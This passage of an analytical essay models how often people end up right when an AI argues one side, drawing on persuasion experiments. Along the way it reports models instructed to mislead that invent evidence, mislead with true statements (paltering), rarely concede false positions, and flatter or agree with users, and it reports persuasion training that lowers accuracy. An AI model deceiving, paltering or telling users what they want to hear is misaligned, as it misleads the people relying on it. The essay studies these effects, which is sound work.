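The second term covers an AI that has the facts wrong but argues against its own answer, and so argues for the true side by accident. When a coin toss assigns the AI's side, *h* is one half, so *q* is also one half however much the AI knows. If *k* is 0.95, *q* is 0.95 for an AI that always argues for its own answer and 0.77 for one that does so four times in five.

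### How often would the AI have to be right?

The quiz gives a rough idea of what a higher *q* would be worth. In Study 1 by Liu and colleagues, people were right 82.4% of the time when Claude argued for the right answer and 55.1% of the time when it argued for the wrong one. If Claude had argued for the right answer in a share *q* of cases, their accuracy in per cent would have been

82.4 × *q* + 55.1 × (1 − *q*).

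The table applies the same calculation to the other persuaders.

| Share of cases in which the persuader argues for the right answer | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek v3 | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 68.8% | 70.7% | 70.2% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 75.9% | 73.3% |
| 90% | 79.7% | 81.0% | 76.4% |
| 100% | 82.4% | 83.6% | 78.0% |
| Accuracy when working alone | 70.2% | 75.3% | 70.2% |
| Share needed to match working alone | 55% | 68% | 50% |

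Claude had to argue for the right side only slightly more than half the time for talking to it to help on balance. DeepSeek had to do so about two thirds of the time, because its arguments for the wrong side did twice as much harm as its arguments for the right side did good. DeepSeek's quiz takers also answered partly different questions and knew more of the answers to begin with, so the comparison is weak evidence about which model gives better advice.

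Quiz takers could also have skipped the conversation and copied whichever answer Claude argued for, which would have made them right in a share *q* of cases. With *q* between 55% and about 76%, they would have done better talking to Claude than copying it or working alone. Above that range, copying would have been more accurate than talking, because people who talked to Claude would have rejected more good advice than bad.

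### What the calculation takes for granted

The biggest assumption is that people would respond to each argument the same way whatever *q* was. Liu and colleagues measured their rates with an adviser that argued for the wrong side half the time, after warning quiz takers that its input might not be helpful. People who expect good advice may follow it more readily, as participants in the puzzle experiments did after seeing an adviser proved right rather than wrong.

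Trust of this kind would increase both the gains and the losses. Claude's true arguments corrected about 41% of the quiz takers who would have been wrong alone, and its false arguments misled about 22% of those who would have been right (assuming that nobody moved away from the side Claude took). Suppose that trust raised these figures to 60% and 40%. With *q* at 95%, accuracy would be about 86% instead of 81%. With *q* at 50%, it would be 65% instead of 69%, and Claude would have to be on the right side 61% of the time for talking to it not to lower accuracy.

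The formula also assumes that the AI's mistakes are independent of the user's. Assigning sides by coin toss guarantees this, but an AI that learned from human writing may share common misconceptions. Suppose Claude argued for the wrong answer 10% of the time, and only to people who would have got the question wrong anyway. It would mislead nobody who was right, but it would lose the chance to correct a third of those who were wrong. Accuracy would be about 78%, slightly below the 80% in the table.

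Another assumption is that an AI free to choose its side would argue the same way as one told which side to argue. The conspiracy experiments show how much changing the AI's instructions can matter.

### An AI told to use only accurate arguments

In their third study, with 818 participants, Costello and colleagues again used the standard version of GPT-4o and assigned its side at random. This time they told it to persuade people without lying or inventing evidence, even if it was arguing for a conspiracy that had never happened.

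| Side GPT-4o argued | Change in belief, Study 2 | Change in belief, Study 3 | Accuracy score, Study 2 | Accuracy score, Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the conspiracy | +11.9 | +4.8 | 77 | 90 |
| Against it | −12.9 | −11.2 | 89 | 91 |

The instruction left the case against conspiracies about as effective as before but removed more than half the effect of the case for them. If the theories were false, the truth advantage grew from about 1 point to about 6. The accuracy scores also suggest that many of GPT-4o's false claims in Study 2 were not honest mistakes, because the same model left most of them out when told to.

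Part of the change came from conversations in which the AI did not argue the side it was assigned. An automated evaluator judged that GPT-4o tried to argue for the conspiracy in 85% of the conversations in which it was told to, and against it in 99% of the others. Costello and colleagues read 60 of the conversations in which it had not tried to promote the theory. It had often started by defending the theory, then ended up arguing against it as it set out accurate information. Belief fell by 14.4 points in the conversations in which it did not try to promote the theory, about as much as when it argued against a conspiracy as instructed.

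If each failed attempt counts as an argument for the truth, the instruction raised *q* from 50% to about 57%, even though the random draw was fair. The evaluator checked only the AI's first reply, so it may have missed conversations in which GPT-4o changed sides later.

When GPT-4o did defend the conspiracy, belief must have risen by about 8 points to produce the overall average of 4.8. An 8-point rise is about 67% of Study 2's effect. Costello and colleagues describe the effect in these conversations as 67% smaller than in Study 2, so they seem to have reported the share that remained as if it were the reduction. This reading fits their direct comparison, which found that on theories GPT-4o was willing to defend, its case for the conspiracy moved people 3.2 points less than its case against, with an uncertainty range from almost zero to about 6 points.

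Roughly half of the truth advantage came from the AI abandoning its assigned side, and the other half came from accurate claims making a weaker case for a conspiracy than against one. The second half depends on the listener being less persuaded by a weaker case, but she doesn't have to spot lies, because the AI has already left most of them out.

### Misleading people with true statements

GPT-4o could still raise belief in conspiracies by paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. In the quarter of Study 3's pro-conspiracy conversations where its claims were most accurate, belief rose by 8.2 points. Costello and colleagues suggest that it stressed suggestive facts, left out context, and placed true claims side by side so that they implied something false.

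Suppose an AI tells Ines that several studies found lower test scores among children who drank more fluoride, but doesn't mention that the children's water contained several times as much fluoride as her town's. She could form a false belief even though everything the AI said was true.

An instruction to say only true things therefore covers just part of what an honest adviser does. A good adviser would also tell Ines about the dose, because she would want to know. Costello and colleagues did not test an instruction to include facts that count against the assigned side, and an AI that followed it would hardly be an advocate.

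In the puzzle experiments, where the AI was allowed to lie, Jones and colleagues found little pure paltering, meaning misleading people without saying anything false. The AI made misleading statements in 68% of conversations when it argued for a wrong answer, compared with 5% when it argued for a right one, but it nearly always made false statements in the same conversations. Of all 3,563 conversations, including those with human persuaders, only 51 contained misleading statements and no false ones. An AI may palter mainly when it is told to mislead people without lying. Some paltering may also have been missed, since even the researchers who coded the conversations by hand often disagreed about which statements were misleading.

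### When the AI gave up a false position

In the puzzle experiments, the AI sometimes conceded, meaning it openly abandoned the answer it was supposed to defend. It did so almost only when that answer was wrong.

| What the AI was doing | Share of conversations in which it conceded |
|---|---|
| Arguing for a right answer | 1 of 1,467 |
| Arguing for a wrong answer | 8.0% |
| Arguing for a wrong answer, to someone who first disagreed | 11.0% |
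| Arguing for a wrong answer, to someone who first agreed | 2.6% |
| Arguing for a wrong answer, in the first conversation | 1.9% |
| Arguing for a wrong answer, in the fifth conversation | 13.3% |

The AI was more likely to concede when people resisted, but resistance can't fully explain its concessions, because it did not also give up right answers when people disagreed. About a fifth of its concessions came in its first message. In 14 cases, it corrected people who already agreed with the answer it had to defend. Some falsehoods were also much harder to defend than others. The question about the sourdough starter accounted for nearly half of all concessions, while 11 of the 30 questions produced none.

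Among people who first disagreed with the AI, it persuaded 71% when it held its position and 8% when it conceded. If it concedes to 11% of the people it is trying to mislead, concessions could lower its success rate with false claims by about 7 percentage points. The true effect is probably smaller, because some of the people it conceded to would not have been persuaded anyway.

The increase over five conversations may be less promising than it looks for someone who plans to talk to an AI for weeks, because the design of the experiments explains part of it. In Experiment 3, the fifth conversation always set the AI against someone who was confident and right, and concessions were especially common there. Another possible reason, suggested by Jones and colleagues, is that models follow instructions less well as a session gets longer. If so, an instruction to be honest with Ines might weaken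 over time just as an instruction to mislead her might.

Most of this protection disappeared with GPT-5, which did not concede once in 702 conversations in Experiment 4. That experiment left out the six questions with the most concessions, but on the remaining questions GPT-4.5 had still conceded in 4.6% of the conversations in which it argued for a wrong answer. GPT-5 also made misleading statements more often than GPT-4.5 when arguing for falsehoods (84% against 66%). Following instructions more closely makes an AI more helpful to Ines only if the instructions are good.

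Flattery was also associated with successful persuasion, but Jones and colleagues do not include it among the differences they describe between arguing for true and false answers, so there is no sign that it favours either side.

### Borrowed reliability

An AI can therefore give truth an advantage even if Ines is no better at judging arguments than the quiz takers were. It can choose the true side from the start, drop a false position when the facts don't support it, or refuse to invent evidence that would make a false position convincing.

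Her conclusion can then depend on the truth because the AI's side does. Suppose that the AI is on the true side with probability *q* whether or not fluoride is harmful, and that Ines starts undecided and ends up on the AI's side with probability *p*. The chance that she concludes "harmful" if it is harmful exceeds the chance that she does so if it is harmless by

(2*q* − 1) × (2*p* − 1).

When *q* is 0.9 and *p* is 0.7, the difference is 32 percentage points, so she tracks the truth to some degree even though she has no truth advantage of her own. If *q* is one half, as in the experiments, the difference is zero. It is also zero if *p* is one half, because a person the AI can't influence doesn't benefit when it is right.

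A patient who follows a good doctor's advice tracks the truth in much the same way, but she might have followed a bad doctor just as readily. Ines has the same problem, because whoever writes her AI's instructions can leave out the one requiring accuracy, and users usually can't see those instructions.

### Training an AI to persuade

Developers may also change *q*, or the accuracy of an AI's claims, while trying to change something else. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The researchers tried several ways to make the models more persuasive and checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims. Extra training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better instructions by up to 27%. Where these methods made the models more persuasive, they also made the models' claims less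 accurate.

One of the training methods shows how this could happen. The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading AI wrote at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the largest predicted shift. If an inaccurate reply had a larger predicted shift than an accurate one, the system would choose it. With open-source models, this method added 2.3 points to an average effect of 7.3.

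Ordinary development can change persuasiveness too. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size, released seven months apart, shifted opinions by 8.6 and 11.8 points. The researchers attribute the difference to OpenAI's post-training, the stage after a model has learned from its main body of text. They estimate that using 100 times as much computing power to train a model as current ones use would add about as much as that difference.

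These results are about the accuracy of individual claims. They don't show whether the same methods would make an AI that chose its own side choose the wrong one more often, because the political issues had no answer key and the researchers assigned the models' positions. A more persuasive AI could also be worth some loss of accuracy. In the example above, if training raised *p* from 0.7 to 0.8, Ines would track the truth better as long as *q* stayed above about 0.77. Below that, she would do better with the less persuasive but more accurate AI.

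### An AI that takes the user's side

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for instance by agreeing with them. Jones and colleagues list agreeableness among the features of AI assistants that could lead people to trust them too much. They cite a 2025 paper by Wen and colleagues, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. If people rate answers they agree with more highly, as the ratings in the conspiracy experiments suggest, this training can reward agreement as well as accuracy.

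The calculation for the quiz fails if the AI is sycophantic. Suppose Claude had always argued for the answer each person would have given alone. It would have argued for the correct answer 70.2% of the time, and the formula would predict an accuracy of 74.3%. But it would have given nobody a reason to change an answer, so accuracy would have stayed at 70.2%.

The table shows what happens when the AI agrees with the user in a given share of cases and otherwise argues for its own answer, which is right 95% of the time. The shares are invented, and the persuasion rates come from Study 1 of the quiz.

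| Share of cases in which the AI just agrees | How often it is on the right side | Accuracy of quiz takers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 81.0% |
| A quarter | 89% | 78.3% |
| Half | 83% | 75.6% |
| All | 70% | 70.2% |

People gain only half as much from an AI that automatically agrees with them half the time as from one that never does, even though the first is still on the right side in 83% of cases. This is because it takes the wrong side only when they are wrong too and most need someone to disagree.

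None of the persuasion experiments can show how common this is, since the researchers chose the AI's side. It is slightly reassuring that the AI conceded a right answer only once, even though many people disagreed with it. But the AI had been told to persuade them, and Ines's AI will probably have no instruction to keep its position.

It is also uncertain whether an AI's agreement makes people surer of themselves. In the early conversations of Experiment 3, when the AI supported a participant's first answer, confidence in that answer fell by 8 points on average. Participants started out about 87% confident, so they had little room to become surer, much less than Ines has.

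She could test her own AI by telling it in one conversation that she leans towards "harmful" and in a separate one that she leans towards "harmless". If it agrees with her both times, its agreement is no evidence about fluoride. Researchers could do the same with many questions. If the AI's side changes with the user's leaning on a share *f* of them, its average accuracy across the two versions can't exceed 1 − *f*/2, just as dependence on Claude's side limited the quiz takers' accuracy.

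### An honest AI can still be wrong

Many of the signs that gave the AI away in the experiments, such as false statements and concessions, arose because it had to argue against what it knew. An AI that is sincerely mistaken about fluoride won't concede, because it doesn't know the right answer. Telling it to use only accurate arguments won't stop it from repeating errors it believes are true.

Sincere mistakes may also be harder to resist than lies, since the human persuaders in Experiment 4 were more persuasive when they argued for wrong answers they had given themselves than for wrong answers they had rejected. Jones and colleagues warn that the same might hold for AI. If it does, a developer could weaken truth's advantage on a question by training the AI towards the wrong answer.

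Participants in Experiment 1 couldn't tell whether the AI had made an honest mistake or been instructed to mislead them. The difference would matter to Ines. If her AI has misremembered one study, she can correct it and go on using it for other questions. But if it has been instructed to mislead her, it may choose even true statements to give a false impression.

An AI might answer 90% of questions correctly and still be unreliable about fluoride. It might say fluoride is harmless whether or not it is, perhaps because most of what it read on the subject repeated the same official summary.

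Ines would also share the mistake with everyone else who asked the same AI. In the experiments, random assignment sent some people towards the truth and others away from it, so their errors partly cancelled out. Suppose the town holds a referendum, and thousands of undecided voters each have a 66% chance of reaching the right answer. If they decide independently, the majority will almost certainly be right. But if they all consult one AI, with *q* at 0.9 and *p* at 0.7, the majority has a 10% chance of being wrong, even though each voter still has a 66% chance of being right.
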